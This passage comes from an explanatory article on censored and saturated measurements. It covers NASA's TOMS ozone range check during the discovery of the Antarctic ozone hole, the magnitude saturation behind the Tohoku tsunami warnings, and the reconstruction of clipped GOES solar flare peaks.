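Ozone is a gas that absorbs ultraviolet sunlight, and most of it is in the stratosphere. Scientists measure the total amount above a place in Dobson units (DU). One DU is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. Chlorine from industrial gases causes the ozone hole, a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring. The extremes in this case are unusually low values, so the lower tail of the distribution matters most.

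### How the satellite measured ozone

NASA launched the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) on its Nimbus-7 satellite in October 1978. The instrument measured ultraviolet sunlight that the lower atmosphere, clouds and ground reflected to space. This light had crossed the ozone layer twice, so less of it returned where there was more ozone.

Fleig, Klenk and colleagues (1982), in *User's Guide for the Total-Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) Instrument*, describe the calculation. For each of six narrow bands, the software divided the returning light *I* by the incoming sunlight *F* and converted the ratio into an attenuation number,

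N = −100 × log₁₀(I/F).

The software then took the difference in *N* between a band that ozone absorbs strongly, such as 312.5 nm, and one that it absorbs weakly, such as 331.2 nm. It converted this difference to an ozone amount by interpolating in a precomputed table. The table was based on 21 standard profiles, which were typical distributions of ozone with height that scientists had derived from balloon measurements. The ten profiles for high latitudes ran from 200 to 650 DU in steps of 50.

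The software accepted results down to 180 DU, slightly beyond the end of the table. Below that, it replaced the ozone value with −999 and assigned quality flag 9, the lowest grade, which marked the reading as unusable. It did the same with results above an upper limit. Fleig and colleagues expected these checks to catch both bad input and cases the algorithm couldn't handle.

Richard McPeters, who later headed NASA's ozone processing team, defended the limit in a letter printed in full in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors would spoil a small fraction of them. Before 1983, nobody had reported a reliable ozone measurement as low as 180 DU.

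Scientists also had theoretical reasons to think the limit was safe. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that scientists expected industrial gases to reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade, with the first signs near an altitude of 40 km, where there is little ozone. The models behind such forecasts described the atmosphere at 30° north. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) criticised the habit of accepting the models' results as global estimates.

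Earlier satellite data should have caused some doubt about the limit. From 1970, an older NASA satellite had occasionally measured values around 200 DU over Antarctica, lower than anywhere else in the world, and scientists couldn't tell whether these were errors. The limit was only 10% below these readings.

### From October 1983 to August 1985

In October 1983, ozone over Antarctica fell below 180 DU for the first time in the TOMS record. Nobody at NASA knew yet, because data processing was almost nine months behind.

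On 10 October, Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to ask whether satellite data could confirm the survey's measurements of around 200 DU at Halley Bay. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while the Goddard Space Flight Center ran TOMS. Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that anyone passed the question on. In a comment below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017), Shanklin recalls that he also wrote to NASA about the satellite measurements and got no reply.

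Bhartia and McPeters write that Goddard processed the October data in June 1984, but McPeters's letter dates the work to July, when quality control showed a sudden increase in flags for low ozone. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life and had already had problems with contaminated optics. After ruling out a malfunction, they looked for a ground-based measurement.

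The only Antarctic ground data then available to the team came from the Amundsen-Scott station at the South Pole. Its Dobson spectrophotometer, which also compares ultraviolet wavelengths, had reported a normal 300 DU for the same period. The station's figures were wrong, but the team didn't know that. In October 1984 the station sent NASA new data directly, which agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague.

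Farman and colleagues published the decline at Halley Bay in *Nature* in May 1985. At the Prague conference in August, Bhartia and colleagues presented the first satellite map of the hole, for 1 October 1983. The map confirmed the British finding and showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent.

The first readings below the limit came 22 months before the Prague conference. The processing backlog took eight of those months, checking took about six, and the wait between the abstract and the conference took eight. The flags caused little of the delay, since the team noticed them soon after processing the data.

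### What the popular account gets right

In the popular account, NASA's computer discarded the low readings, and nobody noticed until the British paper led NASA to recheck its data. TOMS used a fixed limit and a table, not robust statistics, which are methods that limit the influence of outliers. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who obtained McPeters's letter, had heard the story mistakenly told as a warning against those methods.

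The claim that data were discarded is partly right. Under the procedure in the 1982 guide, the ozone value for a flagged reading was replaced with −999, so anyone who used only the ozone values would have found a gap where the hole was. Bhartia and McPeters write of a "large rejection of data over Antarctica". McPeters also wrote that "data are never just thrown out", which is true of the light measurements. The tapes kept the attenuation numbers for flagged readings, and *User's guide for the Solar Backscattered Ultraviolet (SBUV) and the Total Ozone* describes a separate set that held the uncalibrated measurements.

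McPeters and Bhartia's team did notice the low readings. McPeters traces the story that nobody noticed to a colleague who gave a mistaken answer on the television programme *NOVA* and hadn't been directly involved in ozone processing at the time. McPeters and Bhartia are defending their own team, but the conference abstract supports them. They say it was submitted five months before the British paper, and its title refers to unusually small ozone densities in October 1983 and 1984.

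Joseph Farman was more critical in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He said that about 70% of the October data had been flagged and that "no-one was looking at it". But he also said that NASA knew before his paper appeared, and added, "at least they didn't delete it".

NASA could recalculate the ozone because the light measurements survived. The table had no profile below 200 DU, so the team made new ones by extending the line between the 200 and 250 DU profiles. Each layer of a 150 DU profile then has twice the ozone of the same layer in the 200 DU profile, minus the ozone of that layer in the 250 DU profile. A layer with 40 DU in the first and 50 DU in the second would get 30 DU.

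Later balloon flights showed that these profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. This made the values on the first map inaccurate, though Bhartia and McPeters compared it with a later map and found that the errors were modest and the pattern was much the same. Ground measurements provided better evidence. Schmidt notes that the reprocessed record in *Nimbus 7 satellite measurements of the springtime Antarctic ozone decrease* (Stolarski, Krueger and Schoeberl, 1986) matched the values below 200 DU from Halley Bay. *Total ozone, ozone vertical distributions, and stratospheric temperatures at South Pole, Antarctica* (Komhyr, Grass and colleagues, 1989) reports that the South Pole station measured 158 DU in October 1986 and 127 DU in October 1987, both below the old limit.

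### The range check as an anomaly detector

A range check is an anomaly detector that uses the reading itself as the score. An alarm means "bad instrument" or "bad data", and the designers choose the threshold from past measurements. The false alarm rate is the share of accurate readings that the check flags. This rate was close to zero while real ozone stayed above 180 DU, but it rose sharply over Antarctica in October 1983, although nobody had changed the threshold.

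The flagged record was censored, and dropping the flagged readings would have truncated it. The average of the remaining readings could then not have fallen below 180 DU, no matter how deep the hole became.

The check also couldn't detect a gradual decline. Ozone had to fall 40% from a normal 300 DU before the first flag appeared. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, describes a smooth springtime decline at Halley Bay from about 1975. Shanklin found the decline by plotting the spring minimum for each year. Bhartia and McPeters say that the trend surprised NASA, but that 200 DU alone wouldn't have, because its satellites had measured such values before.

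### Single flags and the rate of flags

A single flag is weak evidence of a real extreme when faults are much more common. On each daylight pass, TOMS made 375 to 400 scans of 35 readings, or roughly 13,500 readings. If faults push one reading in 10,000 below the limit, a pass has 1.35 flags from faults on average. If real ozone is that low in one reading in a million, any given flag is 100 times more likely to be a fault than a real extreme, so it is reasonable to ignore a single flag.

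Suppose that real ozone falls below the limit in 2% of the readings. The pass then has about 270 more flags, and only about one flag in 200 comes from a fault. Each flag looks the same as before, but the change is immediately clear from the count, because independent faults at the old rate would produce ten or more flags in only about one pass in 600,000.

This calculation assumes that faults occur independently. But a failing component can spoil thousands of readings at once, so a jump in the number of flags shows only that either the instrument or the atmosphere has changed. The location of the flags helps to tell which. Readings remained normal outside the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the air over Antarctica, and Stolarski notes in *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the hole had much the same structure as the vortex. Random errors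 would not easily explain that, but it doesn't rule out an instrument problem. McPeters points out that noise has more effect when the sun is low, as it is over Antarctica in early spring.

The TOMS tapes already listed the number of readings with each flag at the end of every orbit. But flag 9 covered both high and low values, so its total didn't show which limit the readings had crossed. A worldwide total would also dilute a change confined to one region. Separate counts of low values by region and month would have shown the hole more clearly if someone had looked at them.

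### When the reference is wrong

NASA had good reason to trust the South Pole station, because its ozone readings agreed well with those from the TOMS instrument in most years (*Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, 1986). But from October to December 1983, the station's staff took observations at the wrong wavelengths. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard later reported in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985* (1986) that these data were wrong and could not be corrected.

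The error was hard to notice because it produced a normal value. A range check with a lower limit of 180 DU would have passed the station's false reading of 300 DU and flagged the satellite's correct one. People tend to do the same, examining surprising results closely and accepting expected ones.

One bad reference can have a large effect. Suppose the team had thought a real ozone loss and a satellite fault equally likely, and had believed the station was right 98% of the time. If the loss was real, the station would show a normal value only through its own error, which had a 2% chance. If the satellite was at fault, the chance of a normal value would be 98%. The reading of 300 DU would therefore change the odds from even to 49 to 1 against a real loss.

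A second, equally reliable station with a low reading would bring the odds back to even and show that one of the two stations must be wrong. The companion instrument on Nimbus-7 couldn't fully replace such a station, because its software used the same kind of table with the same limit of 180 DU (Fleig, Klenk and colleagues, 1982, *User's Guide for the Solar Backscattered Ultraviolet (SBUV) Instrument First-Year Ozone-S Data*). Halley Bay had the independent measurement NASA needed, but its data didn't go to the international archive where the team was looking.

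## The 2011 Tohoku earthquake: a tsunami alarm driven by a saturated magnitude

An earthquake of magnitude 9.0, the largest in Japan's instrumental record, struck off the Pacific coast of Tohoku at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Three minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues the country's tsunami warnings, put the magnitude at 7.9 and forecast waves of 3 to 6 m for the three nearest prefectures. The tsunami was more than 10 m high in places, and about 20,000 people died or went missing. The first magnitude was too low because it came from a kind of seismic wave that almost stops growing once an earthquake is large enough, and the instruments that could have corrected it went off scale. Unlike NASA's ozone software, the agency's system hadn't set any readings aside.

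### Saturation and clipping in the same earthquake

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes the two magnitudes the agency uses. The JMA magnitude, Mj, comes from the highest amplitude of waves with periods (the time from one peak to the next) of up to about five seconds. The agency calculates it within three minutes using strong-motion seismometers, which stay on scale in violent shaking. The moment magnitude, Mw, measures the movement of the whole fault. It takes about 15 minutes because it requires about ten minutes of recording of waves with periods of several tens of seconds or more.

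Mj saturates near 8, meaning that it barely rises for larger earthquakes. Rupture spreads along a fault at roughly 3 km per second, so a wave with a five-second period mostly reflects slip on a patch some 15 km across. A larger earthquake breaks more patches, largely one after another, so the shaking lasts longer and covers a wider area, but its highest short-period peak hardly changes. The source of the Tohoku tsunami was about 550 km long and 200 km wide (Ozaki, 2011, *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*). Hanks and Kanamori (1979), who introduced the moment magnitude scale, explain that for such large events, amplitudes in a narrow band of periods reflect only the limits on local failure along the fault.

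The size of the error follows from the definition of magnitude. Each unit corresponds to a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, in energy, so the step from 7.9 to 9.0 is a factor of

10^(1.5 × 1.1) = 10^1.65 ≈ 45.

A standard model of the waves shows why so little of this reached the short-period reading. In a course notebook, UW Geophysics gives the amplitude at frequency *f* as

A(f) = M₀ / (1 + (f/f_c)²),

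where M₀ is the seismic moment, which grows in step with the energy, and f_c is the corner frequency, which is lower for larger earthquakes. Well below f_c, the amplitude is proportional to M₀, so 45 times the moment gives 45 times the amplitude. Far above f_c, it is proportional to M₀ × f_c². If f_c falls as the cube root of M₀, as seismologists usually assume, the amplitude there grows only as the cube root too, and 45 times the moment gives about 3.6 times the amplitude. Part of that growth comes from the longer duration of the shaking, which a reading of the highest peak doesn't capture.

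In a separate failure, the agency's broadband seismometers, which record the long waves needed for Mw, clipped. The Asahi Shimbun's *March 11 quake overwhelmed agency's measurement tools* reports that in Japan only the distant ones in Okinawa and the Ogasawara islands stayed on scale, and that the earthquake also drove instruments in South Korea off scale. Broadband instruments with a wider range would have prevented the clipping but would not have improved Mj, because the strong-motion seismometers had measured the short waves correctly. Saturation is also harder to notice than clipping, which visibly cuts off the waveform, because a saturated magnitude of 7.9 looks the same as an accurate 7.9 from a smaller earthquake.

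### How the error reached the warnings

Three minutes is too short to simulate a tsunami, so the agency had stored the results of more than 100,000 simulations. Its software found the stored case closest to the earthquake in location, depth and magnitude, and used that case's wave height for each of 66 coastal regions. Given a magnitude of 7.9, it selected a case with a much smaller tsunami than the actual one.

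| Time | New information | Iwate | Miyagi | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49–14:50 | Mj 7.9 | 3 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Offshore buoys show a steep rise in sea level | 6 m | 10 m or more | 6 m |
| 15:30–15:31 | Further sea-level data | 10 m or more | 10 m or more | 10 m or more |

The database could have produced the right warning. In its 2011 review of the disaster, *東北地方太平洋沖地震による津波被害を踏まえた津波警報の改善の方向性について*, the Japan Meteorological Agency notes that a magnitude estimate of 8.8 after three minutes would have given forecast heights of 10 m or more from Aomori to Chiba. With the estimate of 7.9, the forecast for Iwate was 3 m. Surveyors later found traces up to 16 m high around the tide gauge at Ofunato, in that prefecture. All three prefectures got the highest category of warning from the start, but the stated heights may have led people to think that the seawalls would hold.

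Nobody on duty had a strong reason to doubt the 7.9. The magnitude and location both fitted a government committee's expectation of an earthquake of about 8.0 in that area. The agency's separate system for warning of shaking had reached an estimate of 8.1, but staff didn't use it because the system placed the earthquake outside the zone where its locations were reliable. Past performance was also reassuring. In the review's comparison of forecasts with observations for 33 tsunami warnings and advisories from 1999 to 2011, the first forecast was almost never too low for earthquakes from the upper 6 range to just below 8. Those results provided little evidence about how the forecasts would perform for earthquakes above the ceiling.

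About 15 minutes after the earthquake, the staff found that they couldn't calculate Mw. GPS buoys measuring sea level 10 to 20 km offshore prompted the warning upgrades at 15:14 and 15:30, without any revised magnitude. The US Geological Survey published 8.9 at 15:20, and the Japanese agency obtained 8.8 from overseas stations at about 15:40. The agency announced an updated Mj of 8.4 at 16:00, which still implied only an eighth of the earthquake's energy. It didn't announce the Mw of 8.8 until 17:30, because updating the warnings took priority. On 13 March it settled on 9.0 after analyzing longer waves as well.

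In interviews in the three worst-hit prefectures, 60 to 70% of residents hadn't seen or heard the upgraded wave heights. The agency had also announced a first wave of 0.2 m at Ofunato, which may have persuaded some people to delay or stop their evacuation. Cyranoski reports in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* that Akira Nagai, who oversaw earthquake and tsunami monitoring at the agency, admitted at a press conference that the low forecast had slowed the evacuation.

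The tsunami also damaged tide gauges or cut off their data, but the agency published the heights they recorded as lower bounds, such as "8.5 meters or higher" at Miyako and "9.3 meters or higher" at Soma. The words "or higher" mark these heights as censored, but the first magnitude went into the database without a similar note.

### The rules since March 2013

The Japan Meteorological Agency kept the three-minute target and Mj for ordinary earthquakes, but it no longer assumes that values near the ceiling are accurate. According to its technical briefing *過小評価判定手法及び想定最大マグニチュードについて* (2013), staff check whether an Mj of 7.9 or more is probably an underestimate. Near the ocean trenches, they also check values from 7.0 to 7.8, because some earthquakes there cause much larger tsunamis than expected from their magnitude.

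The briefing lists five quick checks. One estimates the magnitude from waves with periods of up to 100 seconds, which the software reconstructs from strong-motion records. Another combines the duration of the high-frequency shaking with the largest ground displacement. A third tests for large waves with periods of 100 to 500 seconds. The remaining two use the strength of the shaking 150 to 200 km away and the extent of the area that shook strongly.

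The agency applied these checks to earthquakes of known size, much as an analyst does in an artificial clipping test. The 100-second method gave about 8.8 for Tohoku, and elsewhere the agency says the method reached that value within 140 seconds. It also gave 8.8 for the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010. For a magnitude 8.3 earthquake near the Kuril Islands in 2006, with few stations nearby, it gave only 7.7. The area of strong shaking was about 700 km long in 2011, against 300 km for a magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Hokkaido in 2003. But an aftershock of magnitude 7.2, 66 km deep, shook an area about 380 km long, so this check can give false alarms for deep earthquakes. The agency derived the reference lines for the check on the longest waves from the 2003 and 2011 earthquakes alone, so the check's success on those two is not an independent test.

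If the checks suggest an underestimate, staff replace Mj with the magnitude of the largest earthquake expected in the area. The agency's 2011 plan treats an inconclusive result as an underestimate. The assumed maximum is 9.1 for the Nankai Trough off southwestern Japan, 9.0 along parts of the Japan Trench and 8.5 off Etorofu, north of Hokkaido. Where no official scenario exists, staff use 8.4 if the reading is 7.9 or more. The agency chose 8.4 because it is roughly the lowest magnitude at which the database forecasts a tsunami of more than 10 m for at least one region, and does not claim that it is the largest earthquake possible there.

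The first message then gives no heights, but uses "Huge" for the highest category of warning and "High" for the one below, and compares the expected tsunami to that of 2011. The agency adds heights after about 15 minutes, when it has Mw or offshore measurements. To make this possible, it installed three deep-ocean pressure buoys and 80 broadband strong-motion seismometers, which can record long waves in violent shaking without clipping. While the highest warning is in force, the agency reports observed waves of 1 m or less as "Currently Observing", so that a small first wave doesn't reassure people.

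Experts disagreed about dropping the heights. Cyranoski quotes Fumihiko Imamura, a tsunami specialist at Tohoku University and a member of the working group, in favor. Koji Fujima of the National Defence Academy objected that people can't tell from "huge" whether a wave will top their seawall or where they will be safe. He preferred to wait for complete measurements and tell places with too little time that the warning would arrive too late for them. His objection is reasonable for coasts with good defenses, but a tsunami can reach parts of Japan within minutes, and the 2011 interviews suggest that a second message may not reach people.

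### Treating the reading as a lower bound

Other alarms can likewise use a reading directly as an estimate when it is well below the ceiling, but a reading near the ceiling is only a lower bound. The alarm should then act on the largest value consistent with that reading until other evidence rules that value out.

How far to follow this principle depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the event is much larger than its reading, *C* the cost of an unnecessary top-level warning, and *L* the cost of a warning that is far too weak. Assuming the larger event costs (1 − p) × C on average, while trusting the reading costs p × L. The first is cheaper when

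p > C / (C + L).

If a weak warning does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the limit is 1%. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. If this pattern held up to 9.0, then 10^(−1.1), or about 8%, of earthquakes of at least 7.9 would reach 9.0. That is above the 1% limit, so a saturated reading would justify the stronger warning even before any check. The checks reduce the number of unnecessary warnings and matter more when *L* is closer to *C*.

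The largest permitted value has to come from geology, history or physical limits rather than from the reading, just as evidence about the largest floods has to come from outside the clipped record. Before 2011, the committee's figure for the area off Miyagi was about 8.0. Using that figure as the maximum would have changed the first forecast very little. The 8.4 fallback offers some protection against a similar mistake, but only in areas without an official scenario.

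### The cost of over-warning

The agency's 2011 review illustrates how many unnecessary warnings the rule could cause if used by mistake. For a hypothetical Nankai Trough earthquake, replacing an Mj of 8.0 with an assumed magnitude of 8.7 raises the number of regions under the highest warning from 7 to 28. If the true magnitude were 8.0, 21 regions would get that warning unnecessarily, although the agency could start correcting it after about 15 minutes.

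The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 30 July 2025 (Japanese time) tested how the warning system handles an early underestimate. It didn't test the rule, because the agency has more time for distant earthquakes and gives heights from the first message. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency (2025), the first advisory came 13 minutes after the earthquake, based on a magnitude of 8.0 from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center. At 09:40, with the magnitude revised to 8.7, the agency raised the advisory to a warning along much of the Pacific coast. The first waves reached Hokkaido about half an hour later.

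The forecast height rose from 1 m to 3 m, and the highest wave at a Japanese gauge was 1.41 m, at Kuji. Since March 2013, a forecast of "3 m" has meant more than 1 m and up to 3 m, so the forecast was right for Kuji. But no other Japanese gauge recorded more than 1 m, and most of the coast under a warning had waves that would normally call for an advisory.

The authorities issued evacuation orders for more than 1.9 million people (Kim, *Kamchatka 8.7 Earthquake, 1.9 Million Evacuated 'High Alert'*, 2025). The Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025) lists one death and 12 injuries in Japan. In *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, Ohtomo and Kimura say the tsunami had no direct victims there, and mention heatstroke and excessive use of shelters. Some or all of the casualties may therefore have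 come from the evacuation.

The agency also lifted its last advisory too early by one measure, the 0.2 m wave height at which an advisory becomes possible. It did so on the afternoon of 31 July, and waves of 0.6 m arrived the next morning, probably after bouncing off South America, according to The Japan News' *Tsunami Can Travel Vast Distances Before Striking, Warn Japanese Researchers* (2026). However, the agency judged that the waves posed no risk of damage.

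The first magnitude estimates for the July 2025 Kamchatka earthquake were still too low. The National Tsunami Warning Center (2025) in Alaska used 8.0 after 11 minutes and 8.7 only after 55. Kamchatka's own center first measured 7.0 on a scale based on surface waves, but issued a tsunami warning at once (*Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka*, 2025). Correcting the magnitude did not remove all the error in the tsunami forecasts. *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025* (Nishimae, 2025) lists the forecasts that Japan's agency sent to other countries. For the Russian town of Severo-Kurilsk, the database gave tsunami heights of 0.3 to 1 m at magnitude 8.0 and 1 to 3 m at 8.7. A new simulation, also at 8.7 but using an analysis of how the fault had moved, gave 5 to 10 m.

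Japan also issues precautionary warnings for earthquakes well below the ceiling. In April 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off the northeast coast led to a 3 m tsunami warning and evacuation orders for more than 180,000 people (Kent and Asada, 2026, *Tsunami advisory lifted after Japan earthquake but warnings issued*). The agency later reduced the warning to an advisory and then lifted it. Both this warning and the one in July 2025 came from the ordinary forecasting method, so the ceiling rule didn't cause the disruption that followed. The rule would add unnecessary warnings only after the few earthquakes that reach its limits and look suspicious in the checks.

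## The largest solar flares: rebuilding clipped peaks

A clipped record often still has good measurements from just before and after the peak. Researchers have used these measurements to estimate the peak of each clipped solar flare separately, and tested the method on flares whose true size they knew.

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. Its X-rays disturb the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, and can black out high-frequency radio on the sunlit side of the Earth. The GOES weather satellites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) have measured these X-rays since 1975. According to Mothersbaugh, these data are the primary input to NOAA's scale for radio blackouts.

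### The flare scale and its ceilings

NOAA classifies a flare by its highest one-minute average X-ray flux at wavelengths of 0.1 to 0.8 nm. The classes A, B, C, M and X each start at ten times the flux of the one before. An X1 flare has a peak flux of 10^(−4) watts per square meter. No letter follows X, so a flare ten times as strong as an X1 is an X10.

Hudson, Cliver and colleagues (2023), in *The greatest GOES soft X-ray flares*, reanalyzed the record from 1975 to 2022. Of the 22 flares officially listed at X10 or above, 12 were clipped. The electronics that digitized the sensors' signal ran out of range, at about X11.6 on the GOES-6 satellite and X18.4 on GOES-10, and the readings then stayed flat for between 3 and 32 minutes. The sensors themselves responded in proportion to the X-rays, although astronomers usually call these flares "saturated".

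Most of these flares had an official class at or slightly above the ceiling. Five flares in June 1991 were all officially classed as X12, but the reconstruction puts one at X12 and the other four between about X20 and X25.

The ceilings hardly affected alarms. International aviation rules call for a moderate advisory at X1 and a severe one at X10, according to *Developing a Nowcasting Capability for X-Class Solar Flares* (George, Rodger and colleagues, 2019). Both levels are below the ceilings, so a clipped flare still triggered the right advisory. Clipping mainly harmed estimates of how large a flare to prepare for.

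Newer satellites can measure much stronger flares before clipping. Machol, Codrescu and Peck (2024), in *User's Guide for GOES-R XRS L2 Products*, explain that each X-ray band now has a large sensor for weak radiation and a small one for strong radiation. To determine the flare class, the software switches from the large sensor to the small one at X1. Hudson and colleagues estimate that GOES-16 would clip only at about X500.

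NOAA has also begun to label the old clipped values. Its flare list, which Lucas and Machol (2025) describe in *GOES Flare Report ReadMe*, has a field showing whether the peak was cut off, so a clipped entry can be treated as censored. The first release starts in 1995, so it leaves out 10 of the 12 clipped flares.

The flare scale has also changed. Satellites from GOES-8 onward measured higher values than earlier ones, so NOAA multiplied their readings by 0.7 to keep the record consistent. Calibration of GOES-16 and GOES-17 later showed that the higher values were correct. Flare classes from before GOES-16 therefore have to be divided by 0.7, which turns an X7 into an X10. Hudson and colleagues rebuilt the peaks on the old scale, then converted the results.

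### Two ways to bridge the gap

The simpler method uses straight lines:

1. Fit a line to the last 30 seconds of readings before the signal reaches the ceiling.
2. Fit another to the first 30 seconds after it drops back below.
3. Extend both lines until they meet.
4. Average the 20 highest points next to the meeting point, which gives a one-minute value like those in the official scale.

Suppose the signal reaches the ceiling *c* while rising at a rate *r*, and leaves it *D* minutes later while falling at a rate *d*. Before the averaging in step 4, the lines meet at

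peak = c + D × rd/(r + d).

If the flare rises four times as fast as it declines, the fraction is 0.8d. A 10% error in the rate of decline then changes the estimated height above the ceiling by about 8%, while the same error in the rate of rise changes it by only 2%.

The first line is too steep because a flare rises more slowly as it nears its peak. The second is too shallow because the decline is fastest soon after the peak and then eases. These errors partly cancel, but when the flare rises faster than it declines, the second error affects the estimate more and makes it too low.

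The other method fits a smooth curve to the readings on both sides of the gap:

F(t) = A × (1 − e^(−t/τ₁)) × e^(−t/τ₂).

Here *A* sets the height, τ₁ the speed of the rise and τ₂ the speed of the decline, and *t* is the time since an adjustable starting point. Hudson fitted the curves by eye, and his co-author Edward Cliver did the straight-line fits separately. The curve has a rounded top, so it usually gives a lower peak than two lines meeting at a point.

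### The artificial clipping test

Hudson and colleagues took ten large flares with nearly complete records, deleted everything above about half the peak, and rebuilt the missing part with each method. All classes in this table are on the old scale.

| Flare | Actual peak | Cut at | Straight lines | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 1982 | X10.1 | X5 | X9.3 | X8.4 |
| 15 December 1982 | X12.9 | X5 | X10.0 | X9.0 |
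| 17 December 1982 | X10.1 | X5 | X8.4 | X8.2 |
| 20 May 1984 | X10.1 | X5 | X9.2 | X9.2 |
| 25 January 1991 | X10.8 | X5 | X10.0 | X10.7 |
| 9 June 1991 | X10.5 | X5 | X9.8 | X8.0 |
| 15 April 2001 | X15.9 | X8 | X16.0 | X16.4 |
| 28 October 2003 | X18.6 | X9 | X16.2 | X16.0 |
| 29 October 2003 | X10.9 | X5 | X10.9 | X10.7 |
| 7 September 2005 | X18.1 | X9 | X19.7 | X16.9 |

The straight lines underestimated the peak for seven flares, matched it exactly for one and overestimated it for two. Their estimates were 7% low on average, with errors ranging from 22% low to 9% high. The fitted curve underestimated nine of the ten peaks, by 12% on average.

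The largest overestimate was for the September 2005 flare, whose brightness varied irregularly above the cut. Neither method can detect a second burst that starts and ends inside the gap.

Cliver's team developed the straight-line method on these same flares, so the test is not fully independent. Lucas and Machol list the flares of 28 October 2003 and 7 September 2005 as clipped, which makes their "actual" peaks slightly uncertain. Without those two flares, the straight-line estimates are about 9% low.

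The error may also depend on how much of the peak was clipped. Nine of the flares kept between 46% and 50% of their height. The flare of 15 December 1982 kept only 39%, and both methods made their largest error on it. One flare is too few to establish a pattern, but longer extrapolations should be less accurate.

For the 12 clipped flares, Hudson and colleagues averaged the estimates from the two methods. This average was 10% too low in the test, but they did not correct the rebuilt peaks for that. They give the precision of these peaks as about 3%, which is close to the difference between the two methods. However, both methods rely on the slopes at the edges of the gap, so they can be wrong together, and their average had a spread of 9% in the test. Satellite calibration adds an uncertainty of up to 20%.

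### The flare of 4 November 2003

The strongest flare in the official list saturated the detector on GOES-10 at X18.4 for almost 14 minutes. Two days later, ESA's *The biggest solar X-ray flare ever is classified as X28* (2003) gave X28 as the official best estimate, with a "small chance" of a small revision. Hudson and colleagues found no record of how anyone had arrived at that figure.

Kiplinger and Garcia (2004), in *Soft X-ray Parameters of the Great Flares of Active Region 486*, estimated the peak at X30.6 by comparing the flare with others from the same region of the Sun that had brightened and faded similarly. Hudson and colleagues got X30.5 from straight lines and X30.0 from the fitted curve.

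Other researchers measured the flare through its effect on the ionosphere, which has no electronic ceiling. Very low frequency radio waves travel long distances between the ground and the lowest layer of the ionosphere. Flare X-rays lower the height at which the waves reflect, which advances their phase, so each crest arrives slightly early. Thomson, Rodger and Dowden (2004), in *Ionosphere gives size of greatest solar flare*, used signals from Hawaii and the continental United States received at Dunedin, New Zealand. They matched the phase to the satellite readings below the ceiling and extrapolated upward, which gave X45 ± 5. In *Large solar flares and their ionospheric D region enhancements* (Thomson, Rodger and Clilverd, 2005), a similar extrapolation with the satellites' other X-ray band was also consistent with X45. The reflecting height fell from about 70 km to about 53 km during the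 flare.

Brodrick, Tingay and Wieringa (2005), in *X-ray magnitude of the 4 November 2003 solar flare*, used riometers, which measure how much galactic radio noise the ionosphere absorbs. To test the method, they artificially clipped satellite data from two other flares at 50 to 60% of the peak and recovered the peaks to within about 10%. They estimated the November flare at X40, with a range of X34 to X48, but had to interpolate near the peak because of radio interference.

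| Source of the estimate | Old scale | Corrected scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of GOES-10 | X18.4 | X26 |
| First official estimate | X28 | X40 |
| Kiplinger and Garcia | X30.6 | X44 |
| Hudson and colleagues | X30 | X43 |
| Brodrick and colleagues | X40 (X34 to X48) | X57 (X49 to X69) |
| Thomson and colleagues | X45 ± 5 | X64 ± 7 |

Thomson and colleagues' radio estimate is about 50% higher than Hudson and colleagues' headline figure when both are on the same scale. The two published values, X45 and X43, look close only because the first is on the old scale and the second is on the corrected one.

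The reconstructed peak of X30 is probably somewhat too low. Adding back the average error from the clipping test raises it to about X34, and correcting for the worst error in the test would raise it to X41. If the true peak was X45, the ceiling clipped the flare at 41% of its height, close to the clipping level that gave the worst results in the test.

The radio estimates could be too high, because they assume that the ionosphere responds to X-rays in the same way above the ceiling as below it. George and colleagues note that the phase advance is proportional to the logarithm of the X-ray flux, so small errors in phase become large errors in flux. During a 2013 flare, a roughly hundredfold rise in flux shifted the phase by about 200° on their radio path from Hawaii to Antarctica. At that rate, X30 and X45 flares would differ by only 18°. The shift also depends on the Sun's height along the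 path. Because the ionosphere reacts to radiation outside the band that defines the flare class, an unusual mix of wavelengths could distort the estimates too.

The flare occurred at the edge of the Sun's disk, which hid part of it, so the flare itself was larger than any of these figures. This doesn't explain why the figures disagree, because the satellites and the ionosphere received the same X-rays. Hudson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of X35 ± 5 on the old scale, which combined both kinds of evidence. This estimate is compatible with the known bias of the reconstruction and with the lower part of the riometer range.

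### A break in the tail

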